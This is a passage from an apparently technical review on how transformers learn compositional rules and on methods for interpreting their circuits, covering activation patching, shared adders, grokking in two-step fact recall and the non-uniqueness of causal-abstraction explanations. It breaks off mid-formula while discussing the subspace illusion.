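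Li and Webb's probes support this account. They trained each probe under one rule and tested it under the other, which separates a token's role from whether it is the right answer. At the last position, the probes' predictions matched the role perfectly in layers 0 to 4 and the right answer perfectly from layer 7 onward. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads would emerge only with more varied rules and more uncertainty about which one applies. Each of their prompts also has only one complete example, so an induction head has nothing to combine.

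### What a failed edit can miss

A low flip rate could mean that the network has no rule, or that it stores the rule in a form this edit doesn't change. Adding the same vector to every prompt works only if the network encodes the role in roughly the same direction for all tokens.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens and found that this kind of edit can fail. Networks of the two smallest sizes got 95% and 97% of sequences exactly right, so they must have stored which token was in which place. Yet edits that assumed a separate set of directions for each place succeeded 0% of the time.

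These networks encode a token's position in the size of its vector rather than the direction, which stays much the same wherever the token occurs. When Csordás and colleagues edited tokens at the right scale, the edits succeeded 83% and 87% of the time. Someone who had tried only the first edit would have wrongly concluded that the networks didn't represent position at all.

We can be fairly confident that Li and Webb's heavily biased networks lack a general rule, because they fail the reversed-role test, which requires one. The evidence is less clear for the unbiased networks with 100 tokens, which flipped 5% of the time but showed no accompanying behavioural failure. The late rise shows that something inside them changed, which may have been the solution itself or only the format in which they stored the role. To help distinguish the two, researchers could withhold some tokens from one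 role throughout training, as in SCAN's "jump" test, and test the same network before and after the rise.

### A network with both a rule and a shortcut

A single network can also contain both kinds of solution. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a transformer with three encoder and three decoder layers on 80,000 English sentences, which it translated into Japanese in one version of the task and converted into logical formulas in the other. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only the direct object, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, they described the indirect object ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or the subject ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

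They then searched the trained model for a subnetwork that did better on the new sentences, keeping the weights fixed and learning only which ones to switch off.

| Task and new position of the phrase | Whole model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Logical formulas, indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation, subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas, subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

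The whole model scored over 99% on familiar sentence types, so the gap between the columns suggests that it contained a better solution than the one it used. But researchers needed examples of the new sentence types to decide what to switch off, so the subnetwork doesn't show that the model could handle those types on its own.

Kumon and Yanaka tested whether the subnetwork relied on grammar by erasing grammatical information from every layer in turn, so that a linear probe could no longer detect it. Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced accuracy to almost zero. If the subnetwork was following the grammatical rule, erasing only the information about phrases attached to the indirect object should have reduced accuracy on the indirect-object test just as far, but the subnetwork kept much of its accuracy. They conclude that part of its solution is not compositional.

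This conclusion has the same weakness as a low flip rate. The erasure would miss any grammatical information that the network encodes non-linearly, so the surviving accuracy could still come from grammar. Kumon and Yanaka consider this unlikely because erasing all of the grammatical information was so damaging. To check that the erasure spared other knowledge, they also tested how well a simple classifier could translate single words from the encoder's activations, and found that its accuracy barely changed.

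In translation, the part of the performance that survived erasure emerged by about epoch 200 and then changed little, while the intact subnetwork kept improving until training ended at epoch 500. So the model seems to have learned the shortcut first, then learned to use grammar without dropping the shortcut. Better data also helped. When Kumon and Yanaka added training sentences in which clauses such as "who sings" described both direct and indirect objects, the whole model's accuracy on the indirect-object test rose by about 40 percentage points, and most of the gain depended on the relevant grammatical information.

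### Initial weights and weight decay

Training settings unrelated to the data can also make a network more likely to learn a rule. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies two of them: the size of the random initial weights, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every step.

The task has four operations: a adds 5, b adds 1, c subtracts 2 and d subtracts 8. The network receives a number and two operations, so "23 a b" gives 28 and then 29. It was trained on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs and had to infer the other two, c followed by d and d followed by c. Both subtract 10 in total, which no other pair does, so the network couldn't reuse the result of a pair it had learned.

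With large initial weights, the networks memorised the training data and did badly on everything else. With smaller initial weights, they handled new numbers for the 14 familiar pairs but failed on the other two. They got those two pairs right only with small initial weights and enough weight decay.

Zhang and colleagues then blocked the second operation to see what the network had computed from the first. The inputs "23 a", "27 b" and "30 c" all give 28 after the first operation. In the networks that solved the new pairs, inputs with the same intermediate result produced similar vectors, as expected if the network works in two steps. In networks that solved only the familiar pairs, they mostly did not. The successful networks were also simpler, in that many of their neurons had weights pointing in the same few directions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this leaves less room to store each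 pair separately and so favours the reusable operations. This explanation fits Li and Webb's small transformer, which also learned the rule directly.

The same settings helped on several other tasks, including SCAN. However, for SCAN, Zhang and colleagues held out "turn left", which even recurrent networks had mostly handled in 2017. Ali (2026) held out "jump" instead in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, and a two-layer transformer failed the test at every weight decay tried.

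Ali's main experiment used a similar two-operation task and varied when weight decay was applied. Applying it only during a middle quarter of training gave 93% accuracy on new pairs, about the same as the 91% from applying it throughout. Applying it only in the first quarter gave 15%, which is chance level. Starting that early window 100 steps later raised average accuracy to 61%.

Ali also found that smaller initial weights are not always better. All 12 runs reached at least 84% accuracy on new pairs at a moderate scale, but only eight of 12 exceeded 50% at about half that scale. The timing effect did not appear on a standard arithmetic task, so these results don't provide a general recipe for training a network to learn a rule. Weight decay isn't essential, since Li and Webb's networks moved from a shortcut to a rule without it.

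### Delayed generalisation in two-step inference

The late rise in flips resembles grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and starts to generalise only much later. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of grokking in reasoning, trained a transformer on single facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and on combinations of them, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". Unlike in ABA and ABB, the network has to store these facts in its weights.

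The network fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, when it got at most 9.2% of new combinations right. With around 50 times as much training, it got almost all of them right. A higher ratio of combinations to single facts sped this up, but more data did not. Wang and colleagues explain this by the storage each solution needs. Memorising every combination takes more storage as the number of combinations grows, whereas a two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers for the first step and one in the upper layers for the second.

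The circuit's reliance on a second copy of each fact also limits it. Wang and colleagues left 5% of the facts out of every combination in training, and even after two million training steps the network could not combine those facts with each other. No training example had used them in the second step of a combination, so training did not push the network to store them in the upper layers.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found a further stage after the one Wang and colleagues described, in which the network learns to use a held-out fact in the first step but still not in the second. They also found that the intermediate answer ("Michelle") could easily be decoded from the middle layers while the network was still only memorising, so being able to decode it is not evidence of two-step reasoning.

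*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on the upper layers. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so the upper layers are never trained to look up anything about Michelle from an internal representation of her. When the researchers trained them to do this, using the held-out facts but no combinations, performance on the failed questions improved substantially.

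If the problem is that the layers hold separate copies of facts, one solution is to use the same layers twice. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) did this with a four-layer block. The network first memorised its training examples, then generalised to new combinations of familiar facts, and finally learned to combine held-out facts. An ordinary eight-layer transformer with the same amount of computation never learned to combine the held-out facts.

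This seems to contradict Li and Webb's conclusion that data matters more than architecture, but the tasks differ. In ABA and ABB, everything the rule applies to is in the prompt, so no layer needs its own store of facts. Even when a task does rely on stored facts, an ordinary transformer can succeed with the right training data. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) presented every fact a second time, with a placeholder token that moved its relation ("was born in") to the position it would have in the second step of a combination. The network was trained on no combinations of held-out facts and its architecture was unchanged, yet it eventually answered all the held-out questions in a small artificial world of 200 entities.

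The network generalised fully only when both the held-out facts and the familiar facts appeared in the new format. When training included no combinations, it failed at every kind of combination. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the familiar facts connect the new format to the circuit the network has already learned, which can then use the held-out facts too.

A network that reaches good test scores after a long delay may still lack the two-step circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with looped layers that showed the usual delayed improvement without reliably recovering the intermediate answer. When later trained on new facts, the network memorised them but couldn't combine them with old ones. Networks with the two-step circuit could use a new fact in the first step almost immediately, but needed much more training to use one in the second.

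Longer training does not always favour the rule. Most studies of two-step inference train the network to predict only the final answer, while language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, compared the two using a looped transformer designed to pass the intermediate answer from the first loop to the second. The network reached and kept almost perfect accuracy on held-out facts when trained on answers alone. When it was trained on every token, its accuracy peaked at an average of 78% and then declined, with the six runs ending between 14% and 86%. During the decline, the network could still recall both facts but was losing the ability to use the second.

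## Do transformers reuse the same parts when they combine rules?

A network that can add numbers and look up variables could answer "b = 17, b + 14 = ?" by looking up b and then adding 14. It could also learn sums with variables as a separate skill, or memorise them case by case. With 12 variables and 59 numbers, there are 3,481 sums of two numbers but 83,544 questions that add a number and a variable. A network that reuses its adder has to learn only the 3,481 sums and how to look up a variable. The networks that needed a second copy of each fact to answer two-step questions had to store more because they didn't reuse a part.

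An early test suggested that networks don't reuse their parts. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to compute the last two digits of a + b and of c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. They froze the weights and learned a mask that switched off every weight a + b didn't need. With the remaining weights, the networks still got a + b right every time but c + d only 1% of the time, which is chance level. When they instead switched off the weights that a + b did need, an MLP still got c + d right 94% of the time, and a recurrent network 100%. This means the networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights.

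Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the difficulty. To use the same adder for two pairs of numbers, a network has to bring both pairs to the same place in the same format, but the weights that move the numbers also transform them.

They found a similar lack of reuse on SCAN, this time in a transformer as well as a recurrent network. They trained the networks on all kinds of commands, then kept only the weights needed for a restricted set, such as one where "jump" appears only on its own. The remaining network did much worse on the other combinations, so some weights seem to serve only particular combinations. But the process for selecting weights also penalised keeping each one, so it may have removed weights that a general rule needs only in harder cases.

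### One adder for numbers and variables

Attention might make routing easier, since it moves information between positions. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and an MLP only in the second. It adds modulo 59, which means subtracting 59 from any sum of 59 or more, so 30 + 40 gives 11. Each prompt assigns values to some of 12 variables and ends with two terms to add, which can be two numbers, two variables, or one of each.

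The training data left out two kinds of question. About 30% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers never occurred, either directly or through variables. If 1 + 3 was left out, for example, so were "c = 1, c + 3" and "c = 3, 1 + c". Certain variables also never occurred in one of the two positions in a sum. For example, b might appear only second in training, as in "b = 17, 14 + b = 31", but first in a test question, as in "b = 17, b + 14". The network got 99.4% of the withheld pairs right and 99.6% of the questions with variables in new positions.

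The prompt puts the plus sign before the two terms, so "b = 17, b + 14" becomes "b 17 + b 14 =", with some padding. The network then works as follows:

1. In the first layer, 17 attends to the token before it and picks up a tag for b. The equals sign attends to the two terms of the sum, b and 14.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign uses b to find the number with the tag b, which is 17. It attends to both 17 and 14 and adds their value vectors together.
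3. The MLP turns the combined vector into the answer, 31.

The lookup is a variant of an induction head that sends the number it retrieves to the MLP instead of straight to the output.

The MLP adds by means of waves. The input to each neuron closely matches

$$h_k(n,m) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{59}n + \alpha_k\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{59}m + \beta_k\right)$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the two numbers, $k$ is how many times the wave repeats over the 59 numbers, and $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ shift the waves sideways. Waves suit this task because they come back to the same point after 59 steps, just as the sums do. Write $A$ and $B$ for the two angles in the formula. Squaring $h_k$ produces the term $2\cos A\cos B$, which equals $\cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)$, and $\cos(A+B)$ depends only on the sum of the two numbers. With suitable shifts, the unwanted terms from different neurons cancel and the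 correct answer gets the highest score. The real MLP doesn't have to square its input exactly, but it needs some nonlinear step of this kind.

Exoo and colleagues tested whether direct and variable sums use the same adder by comparing the vectors that enter the MLP. The vectors for "b = 3, b + 4" and "3 + 4" were highly similar, unlike those for different sums. They also closely matched the sum of the two numbers' value vectors. An MLP always gives the same output for the same input, so if the vectors match, the addition must work in the same way. Exoo and colleagues also fed the value vectors of two numbers straight into the MLP, without any lookup. This isolated circuit was right on all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%), including pairs that never occurred in training.

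### How the network learned to share it

The network learned in three phases. In the first 5,000 steps it learned to add plain numbers, while the lookup only began to form. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, accuracy on most sums with variables rose sharply, as the equals sign started attending to the variables and the second layer started matching each variable to its tag.

Until the third phase of training, which began around step 14,500, the network failed completely on sums with b in the place it had never occupied in training. (Exoo and colleagues call this the first place when describing the training data and the second when analysing the fault.) The equals sign attended too weakly to b to retrieve its value. By step 16,000 the fault had gone, although training never included such a sum. Exoo and colleagues trace the repair to stronger attention but do not explain what strengthened it.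 For thousands of steps, the network had a working adder and a lookup that worked for other variables, but it still failed on these sums.

They also give a mathematical reason why the network would share its adder. In a simplified network where the adder and the first layer already work, they calculated how one training step would change the second layer's attention. The largest change makes a variable in the sum attend to the number assigned to it. The adder can already turn that number into the right answer, so directing attention to it reduces the error straight away.

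Reuse also depended on the training data. After 30,000 steps, networks could add all pairs of plain numbers only if at least about 25% of the pairs had occurred in training. They could add two variables only if such sums were at least a fifth as common as sums of plain numbers. Exoo and colleagues do not say whether they also withheld 3 + 1 when they withheld 1 + 3. Even if they didn't, a random quarter of the pairs and their reversals would cover only about 44% of all pairs, so networks couldn't have added every pair just by reversing sums they had seen.

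The detailed analysis of the weights comes from a single training run. A second run showed the same two jumps in accuracy at different times, with the late fault affecting a different variable, k. Exoo and colleagues also report the same attention patterns in other runs, so the general mechanism is probably not an accident. But the design made sharing more likely, because the only MLP comes after the lookup, which leaves one obvious place to do the addition. A larger network could have separate adders in several layers.

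### Using the same part twice in a row

A calculation such as b + 14 + 20 would be harder, because the network would have to add twice. Csordás and colleagues pointed out this limit in 2020. A transformer could use one multiplier for both products in a × b + c × d, since the same layer can process two positions at once, but not for a × b × c. There, the second multiplication depends on the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights. Looping the same layers is one solution, as it was for two-step questions about facts.

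Another way is to write down the intermediate result. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters. In one dataset, the operations were six random substitution tables, and no two sequences of them had the same overall effect. Transformers that wrote only the final string got 0% of new sequences right, even those with two operations. Transformers trained to write the string after every operation were almost perfect. One likely reason is that each written result becomes part of the input, so the same layers can carry out the next operation.

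On a second dataset, with operations such as sorting letters or keeping only vowels, the transformers that skipped the intermediate strings sometimes did well. Pruthi and colleagues found that these transformers mostly relied on sequences of operations from training that had the same overall effect as the new ones. For example, sorting the letters and then removing duplicates gives the same result for many strings as removing duplicates first. Accuracy was 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70% when every test sequence had one. The researchers counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on as few as 1% of inputs, which made the first test very strict.

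A good score on new combinations is weak evidence of reuse if those combinations compute nothing new. The training data also had to vary the positions of operations in the sequence, since even the step-by-step models did worse when operations appeared in unfamiliar positions.

### A shared adder in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours, although a large language model has many MLPs and could have learned to add separately for each. Asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. These neurons also use waves, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers better than they suit a 12-month cycle.

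Feucht and colleagues tested for reuse by patching activations between tasks. For each task separately, they had found the directions in the residual stream that carry its result. When they copied the activations along these directions from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". At layer 18, such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar tasks. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced 14, or sometimes 114. Results of this kind made up more than 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month. Copying a finished answer could not have produced 14, because the correct answer to the months prompt was "February".

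Patching also helped to locate mistakes. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did when asked for the month twenty months after October, patching showed that it had still computed the right sum in 63% of cases. In these cases the shared adder had worked but the conversion back to a month had failed, so the fault, as with b in the small network, was in the connection rather than the part itself.

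Language models don't always break a problem into such steps. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested for intermediate answers by converting Llama 3's middle-layer activations into words. When the three-billion-parameter model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared first. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, even though the model answered correctly. Failing to decode the name doesn't prove that the model skipped it, but interventions on the activations also supported a distinction between solving problems with and without an intermediate step.

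Direct answers were more common on tasks where a roughly constant shift leads from the vector for the question to the vector for the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that this lets the model skip the two separate steps. Even on questions where Llama 3 could do each step separately, the smallest model failed on 72% of the combinations and the largest on 39%.

### What overlapping circuits can show

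Feucht and colleagues looked for one particular operation. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) instead compared one transformer's circuits for ten operations that edit strings of symbols. For the string "J F S", "reverse" gives "S F J", "repeat" gives "J F S J F S", and "echo" repeats only the last symbol to give "J F S S".

To extract a circuit, they froze the transformer and learned a mask $m$ with a value of 0 or 1 for every number that the attention and MLP components output. A 1 keeps the activation, and a 0 replaces it with its average on that operation. Training the mask minimises

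$$L(m) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $L(m)$ measures how far the circuit's output is from the whole model's, $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the number of activations kept, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and size. The mask starts with values between 0 and 1, and training gradually pushes them to one end or the other. On small transformers built from known programs, the method recovered every neuron of the true circuits. In the trained transformer, the circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the activations.

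Mondorf and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of activations in both by the number in at least one. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30, but pairs among the circuits for reversing, swapping the first and last symbols, and moving the first symbol to the end scored between 0.36 and 0.42. Each of these three circuits keeps 16% of the activations, so two random circuits of the same size would score about 0.09. A fairer baseline would be higher, because the circuits' activations aren't spread evenly across components. In the decoder, for instance, the copying circuit keeps many cross-attention activations and almost nothing else.

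The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether one could do the other's task. The reversing and swapping circuits overlapped by 0.42, but the reversing circuit got only 1% of swaps right. The "repeat" and copying circuits overlapped by only 0.27, but the "repeat" circuit could copy 90% of strings. The copying circuit could not do "repeat" at all, although repeating a string only requires copying it twice.

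Similar caution applies to larger models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five language models. With one standard method, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, and performance on a task fell about as much when another task's circuit was removed as when its own was. Much of the overlap consisted of MLPs that the models seem to need for almost everything. Shared parts may also handle only the form of the answer, a possibility that *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises about two yes-or-no tasks.

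Mondorf and colleagues went beyond overlap by joining circuits, keeping every activation that belonged to either one. The most striking result came from joining "repeat" and "reverse":

| Activations kept | Accuracy on "echo" | Accuracy on "repeat" | Accuracy on "reverse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat" circuit | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| "Reverse" circuit | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both circuits | 78% | 69% | 10% |

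Neither circuit can do "echo" alone, but together they do it fairly well. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of some modularity. The result doesn't show that the model combines the two operations, because repeating "J F S" and then reversing it gives "S F J S F J", not "J F S S". The whole model could already do "echo", so joining the circuits may simply have restored enough of the parts it needs. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to the "repeat" circuit would show whether the parts from "reverse" matter specifically. The joined circuit also does much worse on "reverse" than the original "reverse" circuit, despite including everything in it, which is a problem for the idea that circuits are self-contained modules.

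The overlaps are harder to interpret because they depend on the replacement value. When Mondorf and colleagues used zeros instead of averages, the new circuit for an operation overlapped with the old one by only 0.19 to 0.54. That is about as much as the circuits for different operations overlap.

### Modularity as a predictor

If reusable parts help a network generalise, a measure of its internal organisation should predict how well it handles new combinations. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose such a measure, the Compositional Modularity Index, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The index uses activation patching to estimate how consistently a network's internal representations respond when one component of the input changes. In a highly modular network, for example, changing "walk" to "run" should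 affect the representations of "walk twice" and "walk left" in much the same way.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi prove that a high index limits how much worse a network can do on new combinations. If the index on the training data is at least $M_0$, the extra drop in performance, beyond the usual gap between training and ordinary test data, is at most proportional to $1 - M_0$, apart from statistical error. They then measured the index in four kinds of transformer: a standard one, one that applies the same layer repeatedly, one with an added component for relations, and one with a modular design. They used SCAN and COGS, a benchmark in which a network converts English sentences into logical formulas. The correlation between the index and accuracy on new combinations was 0.94.

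Four architectures and two benchmarks make only eight pairs. With eight independent points, a correlation of 0.94 would have a p-value of about 0.0005, but Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a p-value below 0.000001. They must have used more points, perhaps from several training runs or stages of training. Points from the same architecture are likely to be similar, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

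The architectures also differ in ways other than modularity, and any of these could affect both the index and the accuracy. A better test would compare many training runs of one architecture, some of which generalise and some of which don't. Even then, the index would measure how consistently a network responds, which doesn't establish that it reuses a part, because a network with two identical adders could respond as consistently as a network with one. The index may still help decide which networks to examine, since computing it doesn't require correct answers for the new combinations.

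## Can the evidence single out one circuit?

Evidence that a circuit performs a task does not show that it is the only circuit that does. Suppose a network has two identical adders. A research team that finds one of them could show that it adds correctly and that editing it changes some answers. Another team could show the same for the other adder, and both teams would be right.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They asked whether the field's usual criteria leave only one explanation of a given behaviour, using networks small enough to check the candidate explanations one by one.

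An explanation of this kind has to name an algorithm and the part of the network that carries it out. Researchers can start with either. Tang and colleagues first found a circuit and then worked out what its heads do. Researchers who start with an algorithm search the activations for something that behaves like its variables. Yang and colleagues were closer to this approach, since they proposed three stages and looked for heads that fitted each one.

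### Three readings of the same two neurons

The study's main example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. A made-up network shows how several explanations of XOR can fit the same network. Its first layer has two neurons, $h_1 = 2a + b$ and $h_2 = a + 2b$, and its later layers output 1 if $h_1 + h_2$ is between 1.5 and 4.5, and 0 otherwise.

| a | b | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Answer |
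|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

To read the neurons as logical variables, we have to choose a threshold for each one, above which its activation counts as "yes". With a threshold of 0.5, $h_1$ computes "at least one input is 1". With a threshold of 2.5, $h_2$ computes "both inputs are 1". The answer is then "at least one, but not both". Swapping the thresholds gives the same algorithm with the two variables in opposite neurons. If both thresholds are 1.5, $h_1$ is a copy of $a$ and $h_2$ is a copy of $b$, and the later layers do all the computation. All three readings fit every row of the table.

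Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each of these circuits could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, giving about 45,500 readings in all. They also tried starting with algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each candidate.

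These totals probably exaggerate the variety, because two circuits count as different even if they differ only by one connection that does nothing. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove many of these near-duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that more than one circuit still remained. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation.

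As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger and are trained on far more tasks, so we can't use the toy results to estimate how many explanations to expect for them.

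Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Interchange interventions

All the interpretations of the made-up network fit its normal behaviour, so telling them apart requires editing its activations. An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching that tests a prediction from a proposed algorithm. The researcher copies the activations thought to hold a variable from one run into another, makes the same exchange in the algorithm, and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

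For example, the input (1, 0) gives $h_1 = 2$, and the input (0, 1) gives $h_2 = 2$. If we run the network on (1, 0) and copy in $h_2$ from the run on (0, 1), the sum is 4 and the network outputs 1. If we read the neurons as copies of the inputs, then $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ after the edit, so the network should output 0. Under the "at least one, but not both" reading, it should output 1, because $h_1$ is above 0.5 and $h_2$ is not above 2.5.

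The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{exchanges on which the network and the algorithm agree}}{\text{all exchanges tested}}$$

There are 16 ways to combine $h_1$ from one input with $h_2$ from another. The reading with copies is right on 14 of them (88%), even though it failed the exchange above. The two versions of "at least one, but not both" are each right on 11 (69%). So the test rejects all three as exact accounts of this network, although each fitted its ordinary behaviour perfectly.

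If every permitted exchange has the predicted effect, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This is a much stricter test than matching outputs, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. All 159 placements that Méloux and colleagues found had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Large networks rarely store each variable in its own neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search. This method learns a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that transforms the activations so that certain coordinates correspond to certain variables. To intervene, researchers apply $\phi$ to the activations, replace those coordinates with values from another input, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to the original coordinates. The original method restricts $\phi$ to a linear map, essentially a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require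 this restriction, but removing it creates problems.

### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, where the exchanges use activations that real inputs can produce. The proof makes five assumptions:

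- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has enough steps in the right order, to fit the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this is possible because the activations still contain the whole input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the exchange, and produce activations that make the network give that output. Since the map can do all the computation, a perfect score provides little evidence about the network.

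Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They used Pythia models and the task in which a sentence about two people has to end with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible non-linear map, the IIA was almost perfect even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. These models violate the theorem's last assumption, so the experiment shows that the problem also occurs in cases the proof does not cover.

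A second task was to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. In randomly initialised MLPs, the most complex map scored over 80%. But the score for an algorithm that first copies one of the objects stayed near 50% even in trained networks and with non-linear maps, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough, so a perfect map may still exist.

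One reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tracked a Pythia model with 410 million weights through training. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start, while the linear map's score rose roughly as the model got better at the task. The linear map therefore looks far more informative. However, Sutter and colleagues say they have no formal argument for preferring it, and its score sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy. A linear search would also miss the position information that the small recurrent networks studied by Csordás and colleagues stored in the size of their vectors.

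Another reply is to test the map on new data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. Testing on new data seems to me a better safeguard than requiring the map to be linear, because it checks whether the explanation generalizes, as SCAN's "jump" test does for a model.

A third option is to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, since a complex probe can also learn a task by itself, but they never settled how much accuracy should justify a given amount of complexity. At a minimum, researchers can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the score is just as high, it can't be evidence of anything the network learned.

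### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but still defend causal abstraction. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem decades ago, when they argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues respond by separating the question of whether a network implements an algorithm from the question of whether saying so explains much.

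They use the task with two pairs of objects. The natural algorithm checks whether the first pair matches ($B_1$), whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), and then whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. In a network they built by hand, two neurons process only the first pair, computing $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. These values are equal exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so $B_1$ can be read from these two neurons. Two more neurons do the same for $B_2$.

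Suppose a circuit computes $B_1$ and, separately, the final answer $D$ directly from all four objects. It has no component for $B_2$, but we can define $B_2$ as "yes" whenever $B_1$ and $D$ agree, which always gives the right value for the second pair. After this translation, the natural algorithm is an abstraction of the circuit. However, changing $B_1$ while keeping $B_2$ the same requires replacing both the function that computes $B_1$ and the one that computes $D$, rather than just setting one value.

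Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that this circuit does implement the algorithm, because researchers can use the translation to work out exactly how to control it. They adopt a view of causation on which explaining something means knowing what would happen if things were different, and the translation provides that knowledge. They think it would be hard to ask for more if the only aim were to explain one fully specified behaviour of one network.

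Researchers usually want to predict a model's behaviour beyond the small sample they have seen, including its behaviour after more training. A child who compares shapes and faces by the natural algorithm should also be able to compare shapes and arrows, if the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. An explanation built on a contrived translation gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by how well it generalises, and they expect the best kind of map to differ between systems and tasks.

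This defence is reasonable, but it means that a high IIA on familiar inputs shows only that the intervention controls the network's behaviour on those inputs. Researchers need further evidence to show that the network would treat new inputs the same way.

### The subspace illusion

Restricting the map to a single straight direction doesn't remove the problem either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along one direction can change the answer as predicted even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. If $v$ is a direction of length one, the patch moves the activation $h_B$ to

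$$h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the activations from prompts A and B extend along $v$.

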